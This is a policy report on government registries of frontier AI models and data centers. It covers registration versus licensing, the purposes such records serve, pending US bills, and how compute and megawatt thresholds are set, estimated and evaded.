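# Government registries of AI models and data centers: purposes, legal authority to compel reporting, and risks of later misuse

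## What a government registry of AI models or data centers is

A government registry of AI models or data centers is a public authority's record of advanced AI models, the large computing facilities that train and run them, or the companies behind either. The law requires those companies to supply the entries and keep them current. Governments have long kept similar records of land, companies, cars, medical devices and dangerous pathogens. China and the European Union already require some registries for AI, and members of the US Congress proposed new ones in 2026.

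A list counts as a registry only if the law requires owners to report to it, and several useful lists don't meet that condition. Top500, a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, depends on owners choosing to submit their machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found Top500 too incomplete to show reliable trends in AI hardware. The paper's own dataset, built from public sources, covers perhaps 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. The research group Epoch AI tracks 96 large AI data centers. According to its *Methodology*, the database covered about 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide on December 3, 2026, though the true share could be anywhere from 30 to 79%.

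In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield (2026) describes registration in general as a requirement that people, businesses or products be known to a government agency before they can legally take part in a market. Hadfield calls the result "legibility", a word from the political scientist James Scott. On this view, tax offices and regulators can only deal with what they can find.

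### Registration, notification, disclosure and licensing

News reports often treat these four duties as one. An invented example helps distinguish them. Halden AI, a developer, spends a summer training a model on chips in an Ohio data center. Another company, Corrie Hosting, owns the building and the chips and rents them out.

Under a duty of notification, Halden has to tell officials only when a specified event happens, such as the start of a training run or the theft of a model. For example, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, would give developers 72 hours to report a "critical safety incident", such as the theft of a model or a loss of control over it.

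A disclosure rule would require Halden to publish or hand over information about the model itself. Obernolte's bill would have it post a report on its website by the day of release, setting out the model's intended use, any restrictions on it and the results of Halden's risk assessments. A different law could require the company to send the same report to officials in confidence, which would help protect any trade secrets but keep the report from the public.

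Under a registration requirement, Halden can legally operate its model only if it has an entry on a government record. Halden files its name, address, main owners and a contact, perhaps with a description of the model, and updates the entry when the facts change. It does not need anyone to approve the model. An official can send back an incomplete form but cannot refuse registration because the model looks dangerous. Obernolte's bill would also require registration, although it calls the filing a "disclosure statement". A large developer could not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement on file, and the Commerce Department would publish the list of those who had filed.

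Under a licensing system, an applicant may not act until officials decide that it deserves permission. The House bill would require licenses for the outside organizations that check the largest developers' safety practices, but not for the developers themselves. The Commerce Department would grant a license only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its methods are adequate.

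All four duties could also fall on Corrie. It might have to tell officials when it switches on a new hall, register the site before doing so, or get permission to build at all. Senator Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would impose the remaining duty, disclosure, by requiring data center operators to submit information on their electricity and water use.

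A legislature can move from registration to licensing while still calling the system a registry. Hadfield's proposed registry would set no standards and require no tests. But it would make business customers check that a model has a valid registration, so officials could halt the model's use by suspending its entry. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". Once officials can remove a model because of its capabilities, its developer needs their continuing consent, which is most of what a license is. Whether a registry bill creates a licensing system therefore depends largely on the grounds on which officials may refuse or cancel an entry, and on what must stop when they do.

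### Models, compute, clusters and megawatts

An AI model is stored as a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model does its task well. A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is as capable, or nearly as capable, as any yet built. Legislators use different criteria to decide which models qualify. Obernolte's bill uses the amount of computing that went into the model. Another of Warner's bills, the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), uses the model's performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

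Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, short for floating-point operations. Engineers use nearly the same abbreviation for a machine's speed, the number of operations it can perform each second, which this report writes as FLOP/s. *AI Sovereignty* (2026), a paper on national competition in AI, compares total compute to a stock and speed to a flow. Total compute is like the distance on a car's odometer, and FLOP/s is like the reading on its speedometer.

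Speed is a property of a computing cluster, a group of many AI chips linked by fast networking so that they can train one model. In March 2025 the leading cluster was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI. Pilz and colleagues report that it had 200,000 chips and a theoretical top speed of about 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At that speed, Colossus would perform about 1.7 × 10^25 operations in a day, though real training runs fall short of the theoretical peak.

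A data center is the site that houses clusters. Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings with a common owner or operator as one data center, usually if they are less than 10 km apart, whether or not a network connects them, so one data center may hold several clusters.

Legislators often measure data centers by facility power, the electricity that a site can draw, in megawatts (MW). "IT power" is the part that reaches the computers, while total facility power includes cooling and other overhead and runs 20 to 50% higher. For the 96 sites on Epoch AI's list, IT power totals 15,100 MW and total facility power totals 19,600 MW. Average consumption is typically 60 to 80% of capacity. If a statute says only "megawatts," owners can choose whichever measure keeps them out of the registry.

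Power is also an imprecise measure of computing capacity, because some chips do more computation per watt than others. The largest AI data center by IT power that Epoch AI knows of is Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, in Memphis, draws 946 MW but has about a third more computing capacity, equivalent to 1.1 million Nvidia H100 chips compared with 818,000 at New Carlisle.

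### Why models and facilities need separate records

Halden can copy its finished model to another country in an afternoon, run it from a dozen sites at once or post it online for anyone to download. Because a model has no fixed location, a registry has to track it through its developer, who knows what went into it and how it behaved in tests. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers report the model's size and training compute, the amount and origin of the training data, the type of hardware, the security measures and the results of any evaluations. Developers would then confirm or correct the entry twice a year.

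A data center stays in one place and is hard to hide. Epoch AI's analysts recognize AI data centers in satellite images by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and nearby electrical substation. Because diesel generators pollute, owners normally need air-quality permits, which often give the number and capacity of the generators. For one Google building in Omaha, the analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

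Satellite images and permits rarely show who rents a data center. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a site can leave open who uses it and what share they use, because rental agreements are often secret. Pilz and colleagues similarly note that knowing which country a machine is in does not establish who uses it, since customers can reach many of these systems remotely through cloud services. The tenant's name is probably the most valuable information that a compulsory registry of facilities could add to what outsiders can already work out.

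Neither record can replace the other. Suppose that Corrie's chips have a tenth of the speed of Colossus. From the facility record alone, an official can calculate that a single tenant using every chip at full speed could perform at most about 1.7 × 10^26 operations in 100 days. But the official can't tell whether the chips are training one large model, training twenty small ones, or spending the whole 100 days answering customers' questions. The official also can't tell what any of the models can do.

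Halden's entry in a model registry has the opposite gap. It gives the total number of operations, from which an official can infer that somebody ran many chips for a long time, but not where. A slow cluster can reach the same total as a fast one by running longer. Pilz and colleagues also think that power shortages may push companies to spread a single training run over several sites, in which case no single facility's record would show the whole run. To match models with buildings, officials would need facility entries that name tenants and model entries that name sites, and legislators would have to require both fields explicitly.

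### A light register and a heavy one

Two older American registers show how widely registries can vary. The less demanding one is the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) register of medical devices. According to FDA's *Registration and Listing*, the owners or operators of places that produce and distribute devices for the US market must register every year, and most must also list the devices they make there. The FDA says that knowing where devices come from helps the country prepare for public health emergencies. Anyone can search FDA's *Establishment Registration & Device Listing* online, and a notice there states that registration does not denote approval. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), a company that suggests otherwise is misbranding its device. The same rules withhold a few details from the public, such as brand names that would reveal a confidential relationship between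 two firms. Some devices need FDA clearance before sale, but that is a separate procedure, and the register includes only its reference number.

The more demanding register covers "select agents", the viruses, bacteria and toxins that could severely threaten human, animal or plant health. *Registration and related security risk assessments*, a rule in the eCFR (the online edition of US federal regulations), forbids anyone to possess, use or transfer a listed agent without a certificate or an exemption. Before officials issue a certificate, the Attorney General's staff assess the security risk that the laboratory, its responsible official and its owners present, and officials may inspect the premises. The certificate covers one physical location and particular agents and activities. It lasts three years at most, and the laboratory needs approval to change anything on it.

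All this takes a lot of work for a small number of registrants. In 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program had 230 registered entities and carried out 196 inspections. It had 8,902 active security assessments of individuals and denied access to 18 people. It did not revoke or suspend any registrations.

Federal law calls the second scheme registration, but by the definitions above it is licensing. McKernon and colleagues cite the select agent program as one precedent for a model registry, even though they recommend that the registry include no licensing. The FDA's device register is much closer to what they propose.

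### From a proposal to bills in Congress

Governments began with narrower records. New York City started listing its own agencies' algorithmic tools under a 2019 mayoral order, and China announced a registry in 2021 for algorithms that can sway public opinion. In July 2023, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) called for a US registry of the most powerful models. It proposed that developers file in confidence and that the law forbid the use of unregistered models. That October, President Biden signed an executive order that required less: developers had to notify the government of very large training runs and share safety test results. The Trump administration repealed the order in January 2025. Meanwhile, China extended its rules to AI that generates content, and the EU's AI Act of 2024 required providers of "high-risk" systems,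 such as those for policing or education, to register basic contact details. Hadfield wrote in 2026 that the United States had no registration regime specific to AI. In July of that year the idea returned to Congress, where Warner proposed a registry of frontier models and Obernolte proposed a registry of the companies that develop them.

Whether any of these schemes is a good idea depends on why the government wants the information, what legal authority it has to demand it, and what will stop a later government from using it for something else.

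## Choosing the purpose: what governments want to know and why

Governments have at least six reasons for wanting a registry, and each requires different information. A person suing over harm from a model needs its developer's legal address. An export control officer needs to know where the chips are and has little use for the model's test scores. The table roughly summarizes what each purpose requires. Few laws or proposals specify timing, so most entries in the timing column are judgments.

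| Purpose | Facts needed | How fresh | Who must see them |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge of the frontier | Developer, training compute, model size, kinds of data, test results, intended uses | Every six months, and at each major release | Expert staff in one agency; legislators get summaries |
| Early warning of dangerous capabilities | Results of tests for dangerous abilities, including on unreleased models; how the company uses those models; protection of the weights | Within days of a worrying result, and before release | A few technical and security officials |
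| Finding who is responsible after harm | Legal names of developer and operator, address for legal papers, model version and dates of use | Correct for the date of the harm, so old entries must stay on file | Courts and injured people, which in practice means the public |
| Enforcing other rules, such as export controls | Type, number and location of chips; owners, tenants and foreign customers | At each sale, move or change of tenant | Investigators |
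| Emergency response | A contact who answers at any hour; sites where the model runs; who can shut it down; backup power | Always current | Duty officers and grid operators |
| Planning for electricity and water | Location, peak demand, start date, on-site generation, cooling method, water use | Yearly for statistics; continuously for planned projects | Utilities, grid operators and state officials; the public gets totals |

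Most of the conflicts are in the last column. A lawsuit needs a public record. Hadfield points out that company registration gives anyone with a claim a name and an address for legal papers. Hadfield argues that AI agents, systems that carry out plans with little supervision, will need similar registration so that people who deal with one can find the person or business behind it. But evidence that a model can help make a biological weapon should reach as few people as possible. A single record serving both purposes would need at least two levels of access.

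Timing varies just as much. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that signatories to the EU's Code of Practice report on a model by the time they put it on the market and within five days of a confirmed update, and that they send a fresh report on their most capable models at least every six months. These reports are frequent enough to keep a government generally informed, but an official dealing with a stolen model needs a phone number that works the same night.

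### Electricity registers already mix purposes

Power planning offers the best evidence so far because American regulators are now building records for it. The current figures are weak. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) uses planned equipment shipments and models of each device's electricity use to estimate that data centers could take 11.8% of US electricity by 2030, with scenarios ranging from 9.5% to 15.3%. *Information is Power* (2026), a report from the advocacy group ARI, argues that this kind of uncertainty pushes grid operators into cautious and expensive plans.

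Forecasts also go out of date quickly. PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid in 13 states, set out to buy 6,800 MW of extra supply. By November 2026 analysts thought the purchase could be as small as 630 MW, because local utilities had lowered their forecasts of demand from large customers (Howland, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks*, 2026). The US Energy Department wants PJM to be able to track continuously whether each project opens, shrinks, is delayed or is canceled. The department told federal regulators that tracking could also help assign the cost of new power plants to the customers responsible for them (Howland, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*, 2026).

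PJM's board also wanted to use a registry to manage power shortages. In July it proposed to record the location, service area and power supply of every new customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW (Aton, *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, 2026). Under the plan, PJM could have cut power during shortages to large customers without their own generation from June 2027, and would have paid them for it. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) rejected most of the plan in October, saying that the curtailment scheme intruded on the states' jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory (Howland, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*, 2026). But FERC approved a requirement that utilities report loads of 50 MW or more to a large-load registry, according to a Taiwanese news summary (商傳媒, *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管*, 2026).

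The Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal energy statistics agency, faces a different mismatch. In March it launched voluntary pilot surveys, for which it had identified 196 companies (EIA, 2026). In a reply to two senators, its administrator called the pilots a necessary step toward a mandatory national survey. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office wrote in *Warren, Hawley Secure Mandatory Energy Use Reporting Requirements for Data Centers* (2026) that the senators wanted the data to hold companies to account for their effects on local communities and their promises to pay a fair share of utility costs.

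The survey that the EIA formally proposed in November would do little of that. *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that about 1,400 data centers with an IT capacity of at least 1 MW would each file once a year, taking about nine hours. The EIA would publish the results only in aggregate, under a law that protects statistical data, and a national total can't show whether one company has kept its promise. The notice doesn't state whether companies must answer, so the survey may not count as a registry. It also describes only energy data, so water planners would need another source.

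### Asking where official knowledge ends

Hadfield's case for a model registry rests on the first purpose in the table. Before ChatGPT, officials could usually see well enough how AI was being used, because an identifiable bank or employer had built it into a familiar product or decision. General-purpose models are harder to see because they can be used for almost anything, nobody can reliably predict what they will do, and companies build them in secret. Officials can't inspect the most advanced models the way they can buy a car and take it apart, and there is no equivalent of a patent that obliges companies to explain how these models work.

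AI companies hold most of the evidence about the dangers of their models, which leaves governments unable to judge between experts who disagree. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio think AI could threaten humanity's existence. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks the idea is ridiculous and that regulation will needlessly slow innovation. A government that demands proof of danger before it asks companies any questions may never get it.

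Hadfield therefore sets the threshold for registration just beyond the models officials already know. In 2023, Hadfield and colleagues put it slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, then the leading model. Officials had not seen models like those above the threshold, but the group did not claim that danger began there. Hadfield expected the threshold to move as the technology advanced.

For the same reason, Hadfield would keep the reports confidential. The goal is to inform the state, which already collects companies' tax returns without publishing them. Anyone who wants the public to know more about AI can seek separate laws for that.

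Hadfield's argument from ignorance is a good reason to start collecting information, but it is less helpful in deciding when to stop, because officials will always be ignorant of something. Hadfield accepts that governments have to weigh the burden of disclosure against its benefits. The argument also suits some purposes badly. It gives no reason to keep a type of model on the registry once officials understand it, but an injured person may need the developer's address years later, and export controls apply to chips that officials already understand.

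### What McKernon and colleagues would collect

McKernon and colleagues, a group that includes Hadfield, turned the idea into a detailed form. They give the registry four objectives: to let officials monitor frontier models and their risks, to help them enforce rules by showing which models a rule covers, to support new regulation, and to build technical expertise inside government. They also say that a registry should leave out any information that its designers can't clearly link to its goals. Their form would ask for:

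- the developer's legal name, registration or tax number, address and emergency contact, along with each model version's name, release date and market status;
- whether users can obtain the model's weights, training data or source code;
- the total number of parameters, accurate to within 10%, and the average number active when the model runs;
- training compute, including any later retraining or fine-tuning, also to within 10%;
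- the amount of training data, to within 5%, and its types, chosen from a list that includes labeled images of people and genetic data;
- a general description of the architecture, detailed enough for an expert to tell the model from similar ones but not to copy it;
- the total speed of the clusters that train and run the model, and the name of any cloud provider;
- the security measures that protect the weights, data and code;
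- the methods and results of whatever evaluations the developer ran;
- a few sentences on what the model does, its main purposes and any major alternative uses;
- what the developer monitors after release, and which findings would trigger a response.

The proposal's summary includes the provenance of training data as a registry field, but its detailed recommendations do not at first require developers to disclose the data's source or copyright status. Developers treat their data as a competitive advantage, and McKernon and colleagues expect that demanding details would provoke enough resistance to delay the whole registry.

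They also wouldn't ask where the hardware is, because an enemy could use the locations to plan sabotage or espionage and governments don't always keep secrets well. They cite the 2015 breach of the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. The concern is reasonable, but they also say the registry would help identify export control violations, and an investigator looking for smuggled chips would learn very little from a form that omits locations. They recommend, less strongly, asking for the number and type of chips as well.

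Measured against the table, the form works well for general knowledge and would give a court the developer's name. It would be much less useful for early warning, because developers would register only before public release and then update their entries twice a year.

### Is a registry necessary?

Developers already publish much of the information the form covers. McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that some companies publish model cards, documents that describe a model and its tests, and share some data directly with governments. The form takes little work to complete partly because it reuses existing information. But it adds less the more it reuses, because officials could read the published information on the companies' websites.

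Hadfield replies that companies decide what to disclose. That answer is weaker now than it was in 2023, because California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code all call for private periodic reports, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026). They are concerned about models that companies use internally, increasingly to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight. They want developers to disclose these models' capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance, some publicly and some in confidence.

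The best answer to the charge of duplication is probably that a registry could cover models used only inside a company, since outsiders can't read a model card for a model whose existence is secret. But the registry that McKernon and colleagues propose would miss these models too, because the duty to register would start at public release. They concede that a model can do harm before then, for example if someone steals it or its developer loses control of it during testing. They chose public release because earlier oversight would require much more government infrastructure and cooperation from developers.

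Another objection is that officials can learn more by testing a model, with its developer's voluntary cooperation, than by reading a form. Hadfield supplies much of the evidence for this. Some tests need only the access customers have, but many require access to the model itself and to the process that produced it. Even a test with only customer access reveals more than a form, but someone who tests a chatbot's replies about self-harm this way can't tell how often real users raise the subject, and will struggle to find out whether the company has changed the model since the test.

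Testers have to know which models exist, and voluntary testing covers only developers who agree to it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) treats notice of a training run and the sharing of test results as separate duties within one system. Officials who could have only one should probably choose testing if they want early warning and the registry if they want to find the responsible company.

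Critics also doubt that governments have the staff to use the reports they receive. McKernon and colleagues admit that governments may lack the money, and that verifying security measures would take a team of specialists. Hadfield answers that a government would acquire expertise by running the registry, and hopes that the registry would become the "seed crystal" for any later regulator. This is somewhat circular, since the staff would need expertise to understand the reports they are meant to learn from.

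The number of registry filings looks manageable. Belfield thought that frontier AI governance could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies. If ten companies each registered three families of models and confirmed the entries twice a year, officials would receive 60 filings annually. Reports of individual incidents could be far more numerous. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) favors starting with a narrow definition of a reportable event, because too many reports could hide the important ones.

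The last worry is that people may take registration to mean that a model is safe. McKernon and colleagues describe a similar problem, which they call "safety-washing", in which weak tests persuade the public that a model is safe. Yet they also propose a logo that developers could display to show that a model is registered. They would not require any particular test, so a company that had run none could fill in the form truthfully and display the logo. If the law makes buyers responsible for checking a model's registration, a number they can look up would be enough. The FDA's rule against presenting device registration as approval would also be worth copying.

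### A first step toward licensing?

McKernon and colleagues write that their registry is "not intended as a 'foot in the door' for excessive regulation." They then list what it could make possible: licensing based on capabilities or compute, limits on who may use the most powerful models, compulsory on-off switches, outside evaluations, and government audits of companies. They also mention compulsory pauses in development in extreme cases.

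The two passages don't strictly contradict each other. The denial covers only "excessive" regulation, and the group would wait for evidence before adding anything. The group also argues against licensing for now, because safety tests are too immature to support it, and says any later license should be a separate tool. Making later regulation easier isn't necessarily a reason to reject a registry, just as few people would abolish land registries because they make property tax easier to collect.

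Still, the denial reflects the intentions of four authors, who will not run the registry. A later legislature that wanted licensing would already have a list of the companies and could enforce its decisions through the buyers' checks.

Other advocates say more openly that registration could lead to stricter controls. Hadfield and colleagues called it "an important foundational step" wherever policymakers want licensing. Belfield sets out a sequence in which companies would first notify the government of a frontier training run, later submit a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually wait for approval. The duties on data centers would grow similarly, from notification to usage reports and then inspections.

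China's register, like the American one for select agents, is effectively a licensing system. Officials verify companies' filings before allowing covered services onto the market. The register had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organizations by November 2025, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026). Because China made official checks a condition of market entry, its register is poor evidence that an American registry would turn into licensing. But critics are right that the registry McKernon and colleagues propose would make licensing easier, whatever anyone intends, and legislators should consider that when they vote.

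### Stating the purpose in law

The third objective, supporting new regulation, is the troublesome one for anyone drafting a statute. Almost any fact about a model could inform some future rule, so a promise to collect only what serves the registry's goals would exclude almost nothing. A drafter can test a purpose clause by checking whether there is any question it would stop officials from asking. "To improve the government's understanding of AI" would not rule out any question, while "to identify the developers of frontier models and report to Congress each year on the compute they use" would at least make it hard to demand a list of the developers' customers.

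If the sponsors think licensing may follow, they should say so and state in the bill that licensing would require a new act of the legislature. Some companies will oppose the bill as a result, but many of them would suspect the plan anyway, and a denial would look bad next to a list of later uses like the one McKernon and colleagues published.

A registry with several purposes needs a separate clause for each, stating what information is collected and who can see it. Halden AI's legal address could then be public while its test results went only to a few officials, and the location of its chips could be kept in a facility record under different rules. The EIA survey lacks this separation, and senators expect to use its data to hold individual companies to account even though the agency plans to publish only totals.

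Narrow clauses also have a drawback. Suppose Halden files test results under a clause that covers only general knowledge of the frontier, and the results show that its model gives real help in making a pathogen more dangerous. Read strictly, the clause might stop the official who notices this from warning the health authorities. Legislators can write an exception for emergencies, but they will have to define "emergency" narrowly, because an exception for "public safety" would allow nearly every use the clause was meant to prevent.

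## Deciding which models and facilities must be reported

Once legislators have chosen a purpose, they need a rule that determines whether Halden AI and Corrie Hosting must file. Ideally, each company could apply the rule itself, using facts it already has. Existing laws and proposals base the rule on a model's training compute, a cluster's speed, a site's electricity demand, a model's capabilities or its developer's spending.

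Most American thresholds come from President Biden's order of October 2023, which relied on a 1950 defense production law. The order set interim thresholds for models and computing clusters, to apply until the Commerce Department chose its own (Federal Register, 2023). The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which handles export controls and industrial surveys, proposed new thresholds but never adopted a final rule (Federal Register, 2024). Bills from 2026 add thresholds for electricity. Warner's Senate bill on data centers sets its threshold at 25 MW, and the *GRID Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which deals with data centers' power supplies, sets its threshold at 20 MW. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue that the trigger should be the developer's budget rather than any feature of its models.

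| Measure | Law or proposal | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | EU AI Act | More than 10^25 FLOP in total |
| Training compute | 2023 order | More than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences |
| Training compute | BIS proposal | More than 10^26 operations in a training run |
| Training compute | California's SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning |
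| Cluster speed | 2023 order | 10^20 operations per second, in one data center, with links over 100 Gbit/s |
| Cluster speed | BIS proposal | More than 10^20 operations per second, at any number of sites, with links over 300 Gbit/s |
| Facility power | EU Energy Efficiency Directive | 500 kW of installed IT power |
| Facility power | Proposed EIA survey | 1 MW of IT capacity |
| Facility power | GRID Act | 20 MW |
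| Facility power | Warner's data center bill | 25 MW |
| Facility power | PJM's registry of large customers | 50 MW |
| Capability | Warner's model bill | High performance at tasks that pose a serious risk |
| Developer size | FRONTIER Act | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion |
| Developer size | Ball and Ramakrishnan | More than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development |

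### Estimating a model's training compute

For most language models, a developer can estimate training compute by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. The 6 is the approximate number of arithmetic operations per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more operations.

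Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, and McKernon and colleagues cite an estimate of 1.6 × 10^13 training tokens. Its estimated training compute is therefore 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.6 × 10^13) ≈ 3.9 × 10^25 FLOP, which is nearly four times the EU's threshold and well below the American one.

For "mixture of experts" models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, the formula should include only the active parameters. Suppose Halden trains a model with 1 trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active at a time, on 30 trillion tokens. The formula gives 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the EU's threshold. An official who used the total by mistake would get 1.8 × 10^26 and place the model above every threshold in the table.

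A statute also has to say how operations are counted. The BIS draft counts a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations; otherwise, a company could report half the number. But the draft left a gap for models trained in stages. Suppose Halden uses 8 × 10^25 operations for initial training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards for success. The FRONTIER Act, Obernolte's bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would add the two together, putting the model over the threshold. BIS applied its threshold to "any AI model training run" and defined a run as any process by which a model learns from data, so Halden's lawyers could argue that it carried out two runs, each too small to report.

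Ball and Ramakrishnan list harder cases. Training runs often crash and restart from an earlier save, and a drafter has to decide whether the lost work counts. The drafter also has to decide whether to count the computing that generates artificial training data, and how to count a future model that keeps learning while customers use it. They think lawmakers could answer such questions, but that each has several reasonable answers. If states choose differently, one state could cover a model that its neighbor does not. McKernon and colleagues ask for compute figures accurate to within 10%, which looks optimistic until someone settles these questions, since any of them could change the total by more than that.

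McKernon and colleagues would also register any model with at least 10^14 training tokens, at least 10^12 active parameters, or, if it specializes in a dangerous field such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, at least 10^23 operations. The token threshold covers small models with very long training. For example, a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 10^14 tokens uses only 6 × 10^25 operations but would have to be registered.

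### From megawatts to training compute

Corrie knows how much electricity its building can draw, even if it doesn't know how many operations its tenants perform. Suppose its Ohio site draws 25 MW, the threshold in Warner's bill, and is full of chips comparable to Nvidia's H100. Each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, networking and cooling, so the site can run about 17,900 of them.

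Each chip can perform about 10^15 FLOP/s, for a theoretical total of 1.8 × 10^19 FLOP/s. In practice, chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another. At 40% utilization, the site performs about 7.1 × 10^18 useful operations per second and reaches 10^26 operations in 1.4 × 10^7 seconds, or 162 days. It passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 in 16 days and the 2023 order's threshold for biological models in about four hours.

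The same site is far below the 10^20 FLOP/s threshold for a large cluster, which takes 100,000 of these chips and 140 MW to reach. A cluster that fast finishes a 10^26 FLOP training run in 29 days. Under the 2023 order, Halden could therefore train a reportable model in five months on a cluster that Corrie didn't have to report.

Newer chips change the results. Nvidia's GB200, from the Blackwell generation now common in large AI data centers, performs about 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s and needs roughly 2.1 kilowatts, including its share of the power for surrounding equipment.

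| | H100 class | GB200 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips at a 25 MW site | 17,900 | 11,900 |
| Time for that site to reach 10^26 | 162 days | 97 days |
| Site power at which a cluster reaches 10^20 FLOP/s | 140 MW | 84 MW |

Real sites may do slightly worse. Epoch AI's figures for Colossus 2 imply about 0.86 kilowatts of IT power per H100's worth of computing. With another 20% for cooling and other overhead, a 25 MW site with the same efficiency would need about 120 days. Colossus 2, at 40% utilization, would need less than three days.

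The overhead can be much larger. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* attributes roughly half or more of data centers' power demand to IT equipment. If only half of Corrie's 25 MW reached its computers, the H100 run would take nearly 300 days. The EU's directive avoids this problem by specifying the power of installed IT equipment, but Warner's bill refers only to "power demand".

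The measure of cluster speed is also ambiguous, because BIS didn't specify how precise the numbers in each operation should be. It did exclude "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and lets chipmakers advertise twice the speed. Both chips work about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers assumed here, so if 8-bit speeds count, a GB200 cluster would become reportable at 42 MW instead of 84 MW.

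A data center at the EU's 500 kW reporting threshold, filled with H100s, would take about two years to reach 10^25 operations and 22 years to reach 10^26. The threshold suits energy statistics, but a registry that used it to find frontier training runs would include many sites too small to host one.

### Facilities that a threshold misses or catches by mistake

A data center's electricity demand doesn't show whether it does AI work. A site that runs a bank's record-keeping or a video service can also use 25 MW. Warner's bill would cover such sites. Including them is right for planning water and power, but it does little to help officials identify who can train a large model.

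The tax provisions of the same bill do try to identify AI sites. A data center would qualify if it had at least one graphics processor and at least 20% of it was "used for developing or operating artificial intelligence." The law firm King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) points out that the bill doesn't explain how to calculate the 20%. AI racks use a lot of electricity for their size, so Corrie might meet the threshold if it were measured by electricity use but not by floor area.

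Owners could also try to avoid reporting by dividing a site. Warner's bill counts a "group of such structures" as one data center for tax purposes, but its disclosure provisions omit those words. Corrie could build four neighboring halls of 24 MW each and argue that none of them had to report. If the halls were filled with GB200s and networked together, their combined computing power would exceed 10^20 FLOP/s.

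The 2023 order had a similar weakness, because it counted only machines in a single data center. Two linked sites, each with 6 × 10^19 FLOP/s, would both have escaped reporting. BIS dropped the single-site condition and counted machines that were "transitively connected", meaning that if one hall connects to a second at the required speed and the second to a third, all three form one cluster. It also raised the networking requirement from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which would exclude more ordinary cloud computing. But some training methods exchange data between sites only occasionally and can use slower links, so sites using them could escape the rule. The rule might also treat a cloud company's unrelated halls as one very large cluster if fast connections link them.

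BIS expected its thresholds for models and clusters to cover between zero and 15 companies in 2024. The cluster threshold alone would probably cover more companies now. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks average 157 MW of IT power, enough to run more than 100,000 H100s, although a site may contain several separate clusters.

### How compute thresholds go out of date

In 2024, BIS wrote that 10^26 operations exceeded "all or virtually all models in use." The cost of reaching a given benchmark score has since fallen quickly, and in September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that it was falling about 13-fold a year.

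That estimate is for running models, so nobody can convert it directly into a training threshold. But if the training compute needed for some dangerous ability fell only threefold a year, a model that needed 10^26 operations at the start would need about 1.1 × 10^25 two years later, and a registry with a fixed threshold of 10^26 would miss it.

Cheaper hardware has the opposite effect, because it brings more ordinary models over the threshold. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, originally set its threshold at 10^26 operations alone. Critics objected that it would eventually cover far more than frontier models, and legislators added a second condition, that the computing cost at least $100 million. On the assumptions above, 10^26 operations take about 69 million H100-hours. These cost $139 million at $2 an hour but $97 million at $1.40, at which price the bill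 would no longer have covered the same model.

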